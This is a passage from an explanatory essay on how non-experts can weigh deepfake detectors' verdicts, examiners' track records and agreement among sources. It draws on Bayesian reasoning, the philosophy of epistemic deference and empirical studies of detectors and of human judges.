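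Even a well-calibrated score depends on the share of fakes among the files the developer used to calibrate it. If half of those files were fake, a score of 90% means the evidence moved the odds of a fake from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 9. Where only 2% of files are fake, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. One post on X reported a score of 78.9% for the café video. Even on these generous assumptions, that score would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 and leave only a 7% chance of a fake.

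### When the verdict contradicts what you see or know

Detectors are useful partly because they react to traces that people cannot see, so a good detector will sometimes flag a video that looks ordinary. On one influential account, the viewer should then set aside their own impression, because an authority's verdict should replace the reasons a person already had instead of being added to them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) attributes this account to the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who adapted it from Joseph Raz's idea of preemption.

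*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out what the preemption view would mean for AI. The main argument for this view is that if a source is reliably better than you at answering a kind of question, you will be right most often by adopting its answers, and mixing in your own weaker judgement risks lowering your accuracy.

The total evidence view, which Lange prefers, holds that a person should weigh the verdict together with their other reasons. Suppose half of the files are fake, a detector is right 90% of the time and a viewer 60% of the time, on fakes and genuine files alike, and their errors are unrelated. If the verdict is "fake" and the viewer thinks the file looks genuine, the odds of a fake are 9 × (0.4 / 0.6), or 6 to 1. The viewer should then be 86% sure that the file is fake, instead of the 90% that the verdict alone would support. Both views recommend the same decision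 in this case.

Knowledge of the context can matter much more. In early 2025 a US judge sent Postiglione and colleagues a video of himself chopping wood, and they replaced his face with those of two volunteers. AI detectors failed to classify the fakes correctly. The judge knew who had been chopping the wood, so it would have been absurd for him to believe a detector instead. Less certain knowledge can also count for a lot. An editor might have a report from a trusted colleague who saw the event, and might think such a report 100 times more probable if the video is genuine than if it is fake. If the editor started from even odds, a "fake" verdict with a likelihood ratio of 18 would leave only a 15% chance that the video is fake.

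Lange has three objections to preemption, and thinks that each is stronger for AI than for human authorities:

- An authority may not have considered every reason that a non-expert has. An AI system's general success can make users assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
- People who defer completely may become stuck with a bad authority. A human expert may hesitate or contradict themselves, which gives listeners a warning, but an AI system may show no such signs.
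- Someone who gives up their own reasons for an unexplained output has nothing to put in their place.

Lange proposes that users defer to an AI system with an established advantage unless the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. He thinks that few current systems will easily qualify for this kind of deference.

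This rule is closer to preemption than Lange suggests. Lange's user defers to the verdict when none of the conditions holds, whereas someone who weighs all the evidence never stops weighing it. But for media files, the last condition holds very often. A typical detector processes only the picture or sound, so its verdict cannot take into account whether the speaker was in the country that day. A viewer who knows this has a further reason to believe or doubt the file. A viewer who only feels that a face looks real is judging the same pixels as the detector, usually less reliably.

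Another difficulty for preemption, which *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) raises, is that someone can be an expert in a field without being an authority on a particular question in it, because authority also depends on whether their belief about that question is well founded. The examiner in the burglary case who had only a copy from a messaging app may be in this position. A novice therefore cannot decide whom to defer to by considering only the experts' skill.

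### What happens when people and machines judge together

Weighing everything is the right policy for someone who weighs well. Experiments can test whether ordinary people do, and the results depend heavily on who is better at the task to begin with.

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies with 15,016 participants, run when deepfake detectors were new. In the second, people watched one video at a time and used a slider to rate their confidence that it was a deepfake. The website then showed them the probability given by the model that had won a major detection contest, and let them change their answer.

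On 50 short clips of unknown actors, the accuracy of 304 paid participants rose from 66% to 73% after they saw a model's prediction. The model alone was right on 80% of the clips, so the average participant would have done better to copy it. But pooling many people's revised answers beat the model.

Viewers who copied the model would have been wrong about two deepfakes of political leaders. The model gave the fake Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being a deepfake and the fake Vladimir Putin 8%. For the Kim video, 56% of answers were correct before viewers saw these scores and 34% afterwards. For the Putin video, the share fell from 70% to 55%. Groh and colleagues suggest that people had drawn on knowledge that the model lacked, such as whether these men speak English or would say such things. Many then gave up a correct answer because of a confident score. Lange's rule should prevent this kind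 of mistake, since these viewers had independent reasons that the model could not have considered.

Postiglione and colleagues combined people's and machines' answers mathematically, so nobody had to decide how much to trust a score. For each clip, they averaged about six human answers, averaged the detectors' answers separately, and gave the two averages equal weight. On the benchmark, the combination was right on 94.1% of clips, compared with 89.0% for the pooled people and 86.9% for the pooled detectors. On the home videos, the pooled detectors were right on only 60.7%, and adding them to the people did not improve accuracy, which was 92.4% for the combination and 92.8% for the pooled people.

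Combining the judgments of people and detectors eliminated confident mistakes, defined as errors of more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute this to people and detectors failing in opposite ways. Of the 27 confident mistakes in the pooled human judgments, 22 were deepfakes taken for real. The pooled detectors' eight confident mistakes were all genuine clips flagged as fake, but eight is too few to establish a general pattern. Averaging alone would also remove many extreme errors, because the average is far off only when both groups are badly wrong about the same clip. Within each group, the method also gave more weight to judges who had done well on the other clips. Someone facing a single disputed video has no known answers from which to work out those weights.

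People seem to do worst when the machine is clearly better than they are. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, studied lies in written statements instead of fake media. They asked 373 people to judge ten accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident, half of them untrue, with help from an AI lie detector that the researchers had invented. Participants learned that it was right either 89% or 54% of the time. The detector gave each verdict as a point on a scale from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth", and participants answered on the same scale.

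They resisted "lie" verdicts much more than "truth" verdicts. They moved an average of 17 points out of 100 towards "truth" when the 89% tool's verdict was "lie", but less than 3 points towards "lie" when its verdict was "truth". They also moved further from "lie" verdicts that were more confident. This made their judgements worse. Given a true account and a false one picked at random, the tool had a 90% chance of rating the true one as more truthful, but people using it had only a 76% chance.

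The study's title is a little unfair to its participants, because the researchers assigned confidence at random. High-confidence verdicts were therefore right no more often than low-confidence ones, and discounting the confidence did no harm in itself. People who avoid the ends of a scale will also seem to reject extreme verdicts more. The participants' mistake was to overturn so many verdicts from a tool that was right 89% of the time. Those who thought they were better than the tool tended to depart further from its verdicts. Some may also have been reluctant to call a person a liar, which might matter less when judging whether a video is authentic.

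Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that helps to explain the differences. It found that combining people with AI tends to improve results where people outperform the AI and worsen them where the AI outperforms people. This is a reason for viewers to always use what they know about the context, but to trust their visual impression over a detector only on kinds of footage where people do at least as well as the detector. General self-confidence is no guide to this, since Postiglione and colleagues found that how good people thought they were at spotting deepfakes had no relation to how well they did.

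### Instrument or expert

Applying arguments about deference to a detector means treating it as something like an expert, but one could also treat it as an instrument, like a thermometer. Philosophers disagree about which comparison suits AI. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that high predictive accuracy does not make an AI system a genuine expert, and that it can have at most a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

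The philosopher Boisseau (2026) also attacked the analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They add that AI may be a new kind of case, both a scientific instrument and an expert. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, also thinks AI blurs the boundary, because it is a measuring instrument that learns and makes inferences scientists used to make. She does not conclude that it has strong agency.

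Whether a novice treats a detector as an expert or as an instrument makes no difference to Bayes' rule, which needs only the likelihood ratio. It does affect how the novice might find that ratio and who is responsible for a mistake. A novice can ask a human examiner why she discounted the pixels around the cup, and she can lose her reputation if her answer is bad. For an instrument, the useful questions are who tested it, on what, and how recently. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, observes that philosophers of science generally think trust, as opposed to mere reliance, is possible only between agents who are accountable for their actions. By that standard, a juror can rely on a detector but can trust only the people behind it. This seems the safer way to think about present detectors, because their output is worded like an expert's conclusion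 but comes without reasons a juror could question.

### Detectors and epistemic autonomy

Harris thinks that even if detectors became very reliable and everyone learned to weigh their verdicts correctly, people would still lose some of their ability to find things out by seeing for themselves. Video has greatly expanded that ability, but if fakes become indistinguishable from real footage, viewers will have to trust a system they do not understand over their own eyes.

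Harris's argument depends on what epistemic autonomy means. He defends a broad kind, in which people may rely on others as long as their choice of whom to rely on reflects their own beliefs and values. A teenager in a deeply religious community who chooses to follow secular sources has this kind of autonomy. Autonomy that ruled out relying on anyone else would hardly be worth having, because people would know very little or would hold many beliefs that nobody had corrected.

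Harris thinks most people's reliance on detectors would not meet even the broader standard. If a social media platform labels videos automatically, its users have not chosen the detector, know little about how it works, and often distrust the industry that made it. He contrasts this with AI that diagnoses disease from medical images. Doctors can learn about such systems in their training, and whether a tumour is malignant is not a political question. Medical AI also handles particular kinds of data, while detectors can judge footage of almost anything. A person who accepts that they need a detector must therefore doubt a method by which they formed many of their most confident beliefs.

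The self-doubt is a loss only if the confidence was justified. Listeners in Müller and Choong's study rejected one genuine voice in three, so they were unreliable and had reason to doubt their ears even without a detector to confirm it. Harris himself calls the loss of autonomy significant but not decisive. His objection is strongest against labels that platforms impose without explanation, because users cannot choose the source or find out how often it is right.

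He also considers a more modest use, in which a viewer treats an unexpected verdict as a reason to look again. This would preserve more of the viewer's independence, but a second look may not help much. In the study by Groh and colleagues, people were about one percentage point less accurate for every ten extra seconds they took to answer, though this may be because they spent longer on clips they found hard.

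Harris puts more hope in people finding sources and channels that reliably deliver authentic footage, and he counts this as an exercise of autonomy in itself. Readers can use their own judgement to choose a newsroom with a record of careful checking, and then benefit from its detectors without having to interpret a score. The newsroom's staff interpret the score and can also telephone the café.

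## Track records: how often the examiner or detector has been right

Readers who cannot check a newsroom's work themselves can choose it for its record of careful checking only if they can see that record. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has for choosing between experts, but he also asks how a novice could use them. To count an examiner's successes, a novice has to know which of her past verdicts were right, and a novice cannot judge such verdicts.

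### How esoteric claims become checkable

Goldman's solution is that a statement is esoteric only from a particular standpoint. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, people who knew no astronomy could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it is. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, onlookers can infer that she has a way of knowing that they lack, even if they never learn what it is. Repairs provide similar evidence, since a driver who doesn't know which part is broken can tell that the car now starts. Once novices have identified a few experts in this way, they also have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

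Goldman adds that such successes are convincing because lucky guesses are unlikely to explain them. A doctor chooses one medicine out of tens of thousands. An authenticity verdict often has only two possible answers, so luck is much more likely to explain a run of successes. Someone who tosses a coin has a 1 in 32 chance of being right about five videos in a row. If 1,000 online commentators guess this way, about 31 of them will have a perfect record after five videos. A guesser is much less likely to correctly name the street where someone filmed a clip, or the older video that a forger altered, so one confirmed success of that kind can be better evidence of skill than several correct answers of "fake".

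### Which verdicts later events settle

Later events can show whether an authenticity verdict was right. A forger may confess, the camera's owner may produce the original file, or footage from a second camera may show the same scene. Sometimes the new evidence settles only a related question. A prime minister's continued public appearances refute the rumour that he is dead, but they don't prove that his café video was genuine, because his office could have posted a fake while he was alive.

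The settled cases are also a biased sample. Second cameras are common at rallies but rare in private homes, and forgers have little reason to confess to fakes that nobody suspects. Suppose an examiner inspects 100 fakes and catches 60. If 30 of the forgers she exposes confess, and only 2 of the 40 fakes she missed ever come to light, her public record on fakes is 30 right out of 32, or 94%, even though her real detection rate is 60%.

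A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the unit had an error rate of one in 11 million cases, because the agency knew of only one mistake. A 2016 report on forensic science by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology compares this testimony with the FBI Laboratory's own tests, in which the error rate was roughly one in several hundred. An examiner's long experience is similarly weak evidence of her accuracy, because she rarely learns the correct answer in real cases.

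### Testing people on files of known origin

Organisers can measure examiners' accuracy by giving them files whose origin is already known and counting the errors. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of 32 US government intelligence analysts. The images came from a pool of about 100, half real and half AI-generated, with the two halves matched for content. Each analyst judged 40 images, took a 30-minute class on the typical faults of AI images, then judged 40 more. The researchers swapped the two sets of images between groups so that an easier second set would not be mistaken for an effect of the class.

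The analysts were right 72% of the time before the class and improved by 9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 15 points. Most of the gain came from real images, which they had been too ready to call fake. So half an hour with an expert and many examples helped more than the written tips that Holmes and colleagues tested on deepfake videos. Analysts with more than a year of experience in digital forensics did no better than those with less, though each group had only about ten people. All the analysts worked by eye alone, so a juror cannot use these figures to judge how well an examiner does with an original file and her usual tools.

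PCAST distinguishes between two kinds of validity. A method has *foundational validity* if studies have shown that it is consistent and accurate enough for its intended use, and have measured how often it is wrong. It has *validity as applied* if the examiner can use it reliably and did so in the case at hand. PCAST examined methods for matching such things as fingerprints and bullets, but the distinction also matters for media authentication. In the earlier burglary case, even if researchers had shown that sensor noise exposes replaced faces in original files, the juror would still need to know whether the examiner can perform the analysis well and whether it works on a copy from a messaging app.

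According to PCAST, only testing can show that an examiner is capable of applying a method. The FBI (2016) called this claim broad and unsupported, and said it contradicted an earlier report by the National Academy of Sciences. PCAST also wants other scientists to have access to the examiner's procedures and notes, because someone who did well in last year's test may have made a mistake this time. Reviewing the notes takes expertise, so the test result is more useful to a juror.

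### Blind tests

Examiners usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, so they may work more carefully than usual. The tests may also be too easy. PCAST quotes the president of the leading US testing company as saying, "Easy tests are favored by the community." It therefore recommends slipping test cases into ordinary work without telling the examiner, as US airport security does when it sends weapons through its own scanners. Until that is common, it wants jurors to be told that tests examiners know about probably make them look more accurate than they are.

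The Houston Forensic Science Center runs the best-known programme of this kind. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes how staff from a separate quality division invent a case, submit it under the name of a police officer who has agreed to help, and send the evidence through the police property room. Between 2015 and mid-2018, the toxicology analysts recognised fewer than 5% of their blind cases as tests. The most common giveaway was that the quality staff had neater handwriting than the police.

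By the end of 2018 the laboratory had completed about 900 blind cases in six sections, all satisfactorily. One of the six handles digital, audio and video evidence. The total does not show how many of the cases were recordings, or whether any required an examiner to tell a fake from a genuine file. The *Proficiency Test Program Guidelines* for digital and multimedia evidence allow tests to be "open or blind", so a laboratory can meet them without any blind testing.

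*Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Examiners* (Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues, 2022) reports a large study by the US standards agency NIST. The study tested people who recover information from hard drives and mobile phones. That is different work from authenticating a video, so the study doesn't measure how often video examiners are right. NIST also planned to publish only anonymous, combined results, according to *Testing the Accuracy of Computer and Mobile Phone Forensics*, a Lab Manager article from when the agency was recruiting participants. A juror is therefore unlikely to hear a blind-test error rate for the examiner in the witness box.

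### How a good record can mislead

An examiner may have a perfect record only because the record covers few cases. Houston's firearms section had completed 25 blind cases by the end of 2018 and got the expected result in all of them. Examiners who were wrong in 11% of cases would have about a 5% chance of matching that record. As a rule of thumb, if an examiner makes no errors on a number of representative cases, the true error rate could be as high as three divided by that number.

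Examiners can also avoid errors by declining to answer. By June 2021, the firearms section had completed 51 blind cases without an unsatisfactory result, but its examiners had answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. This may have been good judgement, since the marks on a bullet can be too poor to compare. But a novice who hears only that there were no errors will think the examiners are more capable than the tests showed. Software can similarly leave out difficult files. *Fit for Purpose? (2025)*, a test of commercial detectors on political deepfakes, notes that one tool accepted only three image formats and discarded everything else, so its score was based on a smaller sample.

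A single accuracy figure also may not show which kind of mistake a source makes. If 2% of files are fake, a commentator who calls every file genuine is right 98% of the time but never catches a fake. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) compared six free tools on images of known origin. Three display forensic traces for a person to interpret. Analysts using these caught most manipulated images but sometimes suspected genuine ones. The other three were automatic classifiers, which rarely flagged a real image but missed many deepfakes, including every sample made with the commercial generator HeyGen. A novice using one of these classifiers should therefore take a "fake" verdict fairly seriously but will learn little from a "real" one.

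In the spring of 2026, NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sources, ran 15 authentic photos of the war between the US and Iran through five detectors. The detectors wrongly called the photos AI-generated in 10 of 75 attempts (13.33%), and one tool made 6 of those mistakes. The test was small and included no fakes, so it cannot show which tool is best, but it gives reporters a reason to ask for false positive rates on news photographs as well as on whatever images a developer had available.

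### Detectors on videos of crisis events

Detectors often do well on established benchmarks, the shared collections of files researchers use to compare them. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild (2025)* found that models that did well in controlled tests did worse under realistic conditions, and that some gave many real images a high probability of being fake. A larger evaluation in August 2026 found that performance dropped even more sharply on videos from new generators.

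For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,830 real clips of events such as wars, disasters and public health emergencies. They gave nine video generators the first frame of each clip and a written description, and the generators produced 16,056 fakes. This imitates a forger who starts from a real photograph and invents what happened next. They encoded the real and fake clips in the same way so that detectors could not tell them apart by file format.

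They then ran seven conventional detectors on the clips and scored each one by the usual measure, AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing gives 50%. These detectors had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public benchmarks, but on the crisis videos their average ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the generator. In 26 of the 63 combinations of detector and generator, the AUC was below 50%, so the detector tended to give real clips higher "fake" scores than fakes.

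Liang and colleagues also report how many fakes each detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 5% of the real clips. Readers can use these figures to calculate how strongly a particular "fake" verdict counts as evidence (its likelihood ratio), which AUC does not measure.

| Detector and generator | Fakes flagged | Likelihood ratio of "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-detector average, generator they caught most often | 7.5% | 1.5 |
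| Seven-detector average, generator they caught least often | 2.8% | 0.6 |
| Seven-detector average, all nine generators | 5.4% | 1.1 |
| ForgeLens, on the generator it caught most often | 25.2% | 5.0 |
| ForgeLens, on Seedance 2.0 | 3.1% | 0.6 |

When a detector is 1.1 times as likely to flag a fake clip as a real one, a flag raises a 50% chance of a fake to only about 52%. "No sign of manipulation" is just as uninformative, since these detectors give that verdict to about 95% of both real and fake clips. ForgeLens caught the most fakes on average, but its flag is decent evidence of a fake if the forger would have used one generator and worthless if the forger would have used another. A viewer of a disputed clip does not know which generator that would be.

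The old results did not even show which detector to prefer. Liang and colleagues compared six detectors' rankings on one public benchmark with their rankings on the crisis videos, and found a correlation of only 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order. The second-place detector fell to sixth, and the last-place detector rose to third.

The test was deliberately hard, and the public benchmarks used different material, so the drop does not measure the effect of new generators alone. The results for these seven detectors also do not apply to every system. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, did better when asked whether clips were real, but its average accuracy of 63.4% across real and fake clips is still poor evidence for a verdict about a war. Copies that have passed through social media may be harder to judge. When the researchers simulated the changes that sharing makes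 to a clip, the share of fakes caught by AI models specially trained to detect them fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

### Why confidence fails on new generators

A weak detector would do less harm if its scores reflected its uncertainty. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) tested this with three detectors trained on face swaps and fakes from a range of generators. For each generator, he measured how well the detector separated real from fake and how badly calibrated its scores were. The worse a detector was at recognising a generator's fakes, the worse calibrated its scores were, with correlations between -0.95 and -0.98 for the two measures.

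Developers can correct a detector's scores by testing it on labelled files and adjusting its percentages to match the results. When Biswas fitted this correction to familiar fakes and applied it to generators that were new to the main detector, it failed in the same pattern, again with a correlation of -0.98. When he instead fitted it to labelled files from the new generator, the remaining error was between about 1 and 6 percentage points, even for detectors whose accuracy was close to chance. But a detector that only guesses becomes well calibrated by giving every file a score near the base rate of fakes, which doesn't help a viewer judge whether a particular file is fake.

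Biswas found that a generator's release date made no separate difference to calibration once he accounted for how well the detector recognised its fakes, although he had expected calibration to be worse for newer generators. An old but unfamiliar generator can therefore harm calibration as much as a new one. He also found that when a detector's scores for a batch of files generally show low confidence, its calibration on that batch is probably poor. This partial warning sign requires no labelled files. It could help a platform that receives thousands of files from one source, but not a juror with a single recording.

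### When experts follow the best record

Suppose that every past verdict were public and correctly marked. Experts could then find the best performers among them and learn from them, and novices could trust whomever the experts admired. Huang, in *Track Records*, used a computer simulation to show that this can go wrong. It works as follows:

1. A coin has a fixed chance of landing heads, which is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. A group of scientists tries to find out which.
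2. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her opinion by Bayes' rule, but with random errors. Some scientists make larger errors than others.
3. Everyone can see how well everyone else's opinions have predicted the tosses so far. A scientist who gave heads a 30% chance scores 0.91 if the coin lands tails and 0.51 if it lands heads, and her record is the average of her scores.
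4. Each scientist averages the opinions of the people with the best records. The choosiest consult only the top 5% of the group, and the least choosy consult the top half.
5. She combines that average with the opinion she formed from her own toss. Some scientists rely mostly on others and some mostly on themselves.

Huang ran the simulation 600 times for 100 rounds each and compared it with a version in which scientists ranked one another but formed their opinions only from their own tosses. The scientists who learned from the best performers were less accurate on average. The most consulted scientists were also much less likely to be the most accurate, so a novice who trusted them would have done worse too.

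In the early rounds, some scientists have good records by luck, and many others adopt their opinions, including the mistaken ones. After that, the group's opinions are so similar that the records can no longer be used to distinguish good scientists from bad. If the true chance of heads were 70%, for example, someone who believed 70% and someone who believed 72% would predict the tosses almost equally well.

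Huang tried two remedies. Accuracy improved greatly when scientists waited until the 51st toss before consulting anyone. It improved only modestly when half of them chose at random whom to consult, because they sometimes listened to people with poor records.

Some of these assumptions suit detectors better than others. Early luck is a real danger when a test has only 15 photographs. But an ordinary detector scores a file without using other detectors' results, so it is more like a scientist who relies on her own tosses. Copying is more likely among people, for instance if developers all imitate the design that won the last contest. The model also contains no pure novices. A reader who chooses an examiner by track record does not make that examiner less accurate, so Huang's result is mainly a warning about trusting an expert because other experts do.

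The simulation's assumption that the coin never changes fits detectors worst. Waiting works in the simulation because every toss is evidence about the same coin, but a detector's successes in 2024 may be little evidence of how it will perform on a generator released last month. Testing many recent files at once avoids both the risk that a short record is luck and the risk that a long one is out of date, which is a good reason to prefer a large new benchmark to years of accumulated successes.

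### Questions to ask about an accuracy figure

A novice can ask most of the following questions without knowing any forensics, but judging whether the test files were similar enough to the disputed one may take expertise. Levy's objection applies to that question, and a novice who cannot get an answer from someone they already trust should give the figure less weight.

- What share of the fakes did the source catch, and what share of the genuine files did it wrongly flag?
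- Does the figure describe this examiner or this version of the software, or only the method in general?
- How did the testers know where each file came from? If they relied on another detector's verdict, the figure shows agreement and not accuracy.
- Were the files of the same kind as the disputed one, and in the same condition? A result for clean studio portraits says little about a compressed clip of an explosion.
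- When did the test take place, and did it include fakes from generators that the developer had not used in training?
- How many files were there, and what happened to those that the source rejected or called inconclusive?
- Did the examiner know that it was a test, and did whoever ran it have anything to gain from a good result?

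## Agreement among experts and detectors

When nobody knows an examiner's error rate on recent files like the disputed one, a novice can still ask whether other examiners agree with her. If five examiners call a video fake and one calls it genuine, most people would side with the five. The argument for doing so is that as long as each examiner does better than chance, each "fake" verdict is some evidence of a fake, so more verdicts should mean more evidence. A novice could settle many disputes by counting verdicts if this were always true.

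### Goldman's case against counting

Goldman objects with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion about a video, hearing a thousand followers repeat it gives you no further reason to believe him. This is true even though the followers, who share all his opinions, are right exactly as often as he is. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four got it from the same source and none of them checked it.

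Goldman uses Bayes' rule to make the point exact. Let H be the statement that the video is fake. X(H) means that one expert, X, believes H, and Y(H) means that a second expert, Y, believes it too. P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. The likelihood ratio of the two verdicts together is then:

[P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) & H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) & not-H)]

The left-hand fraction is the likelihood ratio of X's verdict alone, and the right-hand fraction is what Y's agreement adds. A blind follower agrees with X for certain, whether or not the video is fake, so the right-hand fraction is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The same is true of someone who repeats X's verdict 80% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y's agreement is extra evidence only if:

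P(Y(H) | X(H) & H) > P(Y(H) | X(H) & not-H)

In words, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X correctly calls a video fake than when X mistakenly calls a genuine video fake. This does not require full conditional independence, where the truth about the video accounts for all of the agreement between X and Y.

A second expert, Y, can meet the condition in two ways. She may form her opinion independently of the first expert, X, for example by running her own analysis before she hears his verdict. Or she may start from X's reasons, look for objections he never considered, and agree only after answering them. A second examiner who reads the first one's notes critically can therefore add evidence, even though her opinion partly depends on his.

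### What a second detector adds

In the earlier example, the detector's "fake" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 18. Among 10,000 files with a 2% base rate of fakes, it flags 180 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 genuine files. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates also flags a file that the first has flagged. The table shows three ways the two detectors might be related.

| Second detector | Fakes both flag | Genuine files both flag | Chance of a fake after two flags |
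|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the first detector's | 162 | about 25 | 87% |
| Repeats 95% of the first detector's correct flags and 60% of its false ones | 171 | 294 | 37% |
| Copies the first detector | 180 | 490 | 27% |

One flag already gives 27%, so the detector that copies the first adds nothing. The detector in the middle row meets Goldman's condition but adds only 10 points, because it repeats most of the first detector's false alarms. Each detector's individual record is the same in all three rows, so even a novice who knows both error rates exactly can't tell whether two flags mean 87% or 27%.

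A second opinion from a similar source may be worth getting, mainly because it might differ from the first, and disagreement can be informative even where agreement is not. For example, if the detector in the middle row finds no sign of manipulation in a file that the first one flagged, the chance that the file is fake falls from 27% to about 4%.

Goldman also considers cases where experts disagree. A smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of each other. Suppose three websites call a video fake because they all ran the detector above, while two examiners, with the same error rates as the detector but unrelated errors, find no sign of manipulation. Someone who started at even odds and counted five separate verdicts would be 98% sure that the video was fake. Counting the three websites as one verdict reduces that to 17%.

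### Coady's reply and Levy's doubt

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but rejects what he calls the non-independence principle, on which Goldman's objection rests. He argues that the principle is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the guru and rumour examples are unconvincing. He ends with a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

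A follower's agreement can sometimes add evidence. A careful editor who has watched many examiners at work might accept one examiner's verdicts without checking them. The editor's agreement is evidence that the examiner is good, so a novice who knew little about the examiner should now take her verdict more seriously, though the agreement adds no other evidence about the video. Goldman's formula leaves this out because it treats the expert's reliability as already known. But ten such editors who had all watched the same ten cases would add little more evidence than one.

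Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people who can see earlier decisions reasonably stop relying on their own evidence. Suppose that fact-checkers announce verdicts on a video one after another, each has private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time, and everyone starts from even odds. If the first two follow their own evidence and say "fake", a third whose evidence suggests "genuine" should still say "fake", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so twenty unanimous verdicts can reflect only two pieces of evidence even though every fact-checker has reasoned well. The chance that the video is fake is then 69%, whereas twenty independent verdicts would have made it almost certain.

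A novice therefore needs to know how an agreement came about. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume independence until they have evidence against it. Goldman disagrees, since people in the same field very often share influences. But he thinks a novice may presume some independence among scientists who criticise one another's work.

Levy doubts that novices can judge whether experts reached their views independently, because this, like judging the other cues, takes expertise. He accepts that a consensus is strong evidence, but people who reject one usually object to how it formed rather than deny that it exists, as when climate contrarians accuse climate scientists of groupthink. Some dependence is also normal in good science. A biologist relies on the theory of evolution without being an expert in it, and co-authors usually can't repeat each other's work.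 How much reliance on others is healthy varies from field to field, so an outsider who finds that experts rely on one another has not yet found anything wrong. This is a good reply to someone who dismisses a consensus because its members read each other's papers, but it is less of an obstacle for a novice who only wants to know whether two websites ran the same software.

### Why different detectors make the same mistakes

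Detectors can make the same errors, even though none relies on another's verdict, because developers train them on the same files. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) describes two standard benchmarks for AI-made images. In one, developers train detectors on fakes from a single generator, ProGAN, and in the other on fakes from an early version of Stable Diffusion. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) compares six recent detectors, two of them trained on the same combination of real photos and ProGAN fakes.

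Ricker and colleagues show how a flaw in the training files becomes a systematic error. They trained a detector on 800 real photos that they had compressed as JPEGs and 800 uncompressed fakes. It learned to associate compression with real photos, so compressing a fake made it score as more genuine. When they compressed the fakes instead, the detector made the opposite mistake. Two detectors trained on a collection with such a flaw could agree for a reason unrelated to whether the file is fake.

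Training detectors on different images doesn't guarantee different errors either. Two of the six published detectors, AIDE and SPAI, were trained on different photos and on output from different generators, yet stronger compression pushed both detectors' scores towards "real". Ricker and colleagues think this may be because both rely on fine detail that compression removes. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that detectors of several designs, including two commercial services, fell towards chance on the same partly edited images because they relied on one shared trace.

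Several scores may also come from one detector. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, built a system that combines five scores, but three of these come from versions of one detector, AIDE, that differ only in their training. On 2,000 images of faces, two of these versions disagreed 14% of the time, while the average pair of scores disagreed 34% of the time. All three versions also prepare images in the same way, so when the researchers fed in a malformed image that broke this step, none of the three returned a score. The only detector still working rated the image as almost certainly real, but the system reported a 99.85% chance that AI had made it, because its training had not covered missing scores. Singh and colleagues now recommend giving no verdict unless at least two detectors of different design have responded.

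Combining detectors with different weaknesses can give better results than using either one alone. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis (2026)* reports on two face-forgery detectors that learned from different data and react to different traces. Their AUCs were 91.3% and 90% separately, and 94% when their outputs were averaged. A reader who asks several chatbots about a video should be more cautious, since language models can give the same wrong answers, a pattern that *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models (2026)* examines.

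### How much detectors' errors overlap

Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, measured how far detectors catch the same AI images. Ali ran three freely available detectors on 2,000 images that X users had posted as the work of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, and on 2,000 photos uploaded to Flickr by early 2014. A smaller set of 400 images also went through a commercial detector. Ali scored the overlap between each pair of detectors on a scale where 0 means their catches are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The highest score was 0.35.

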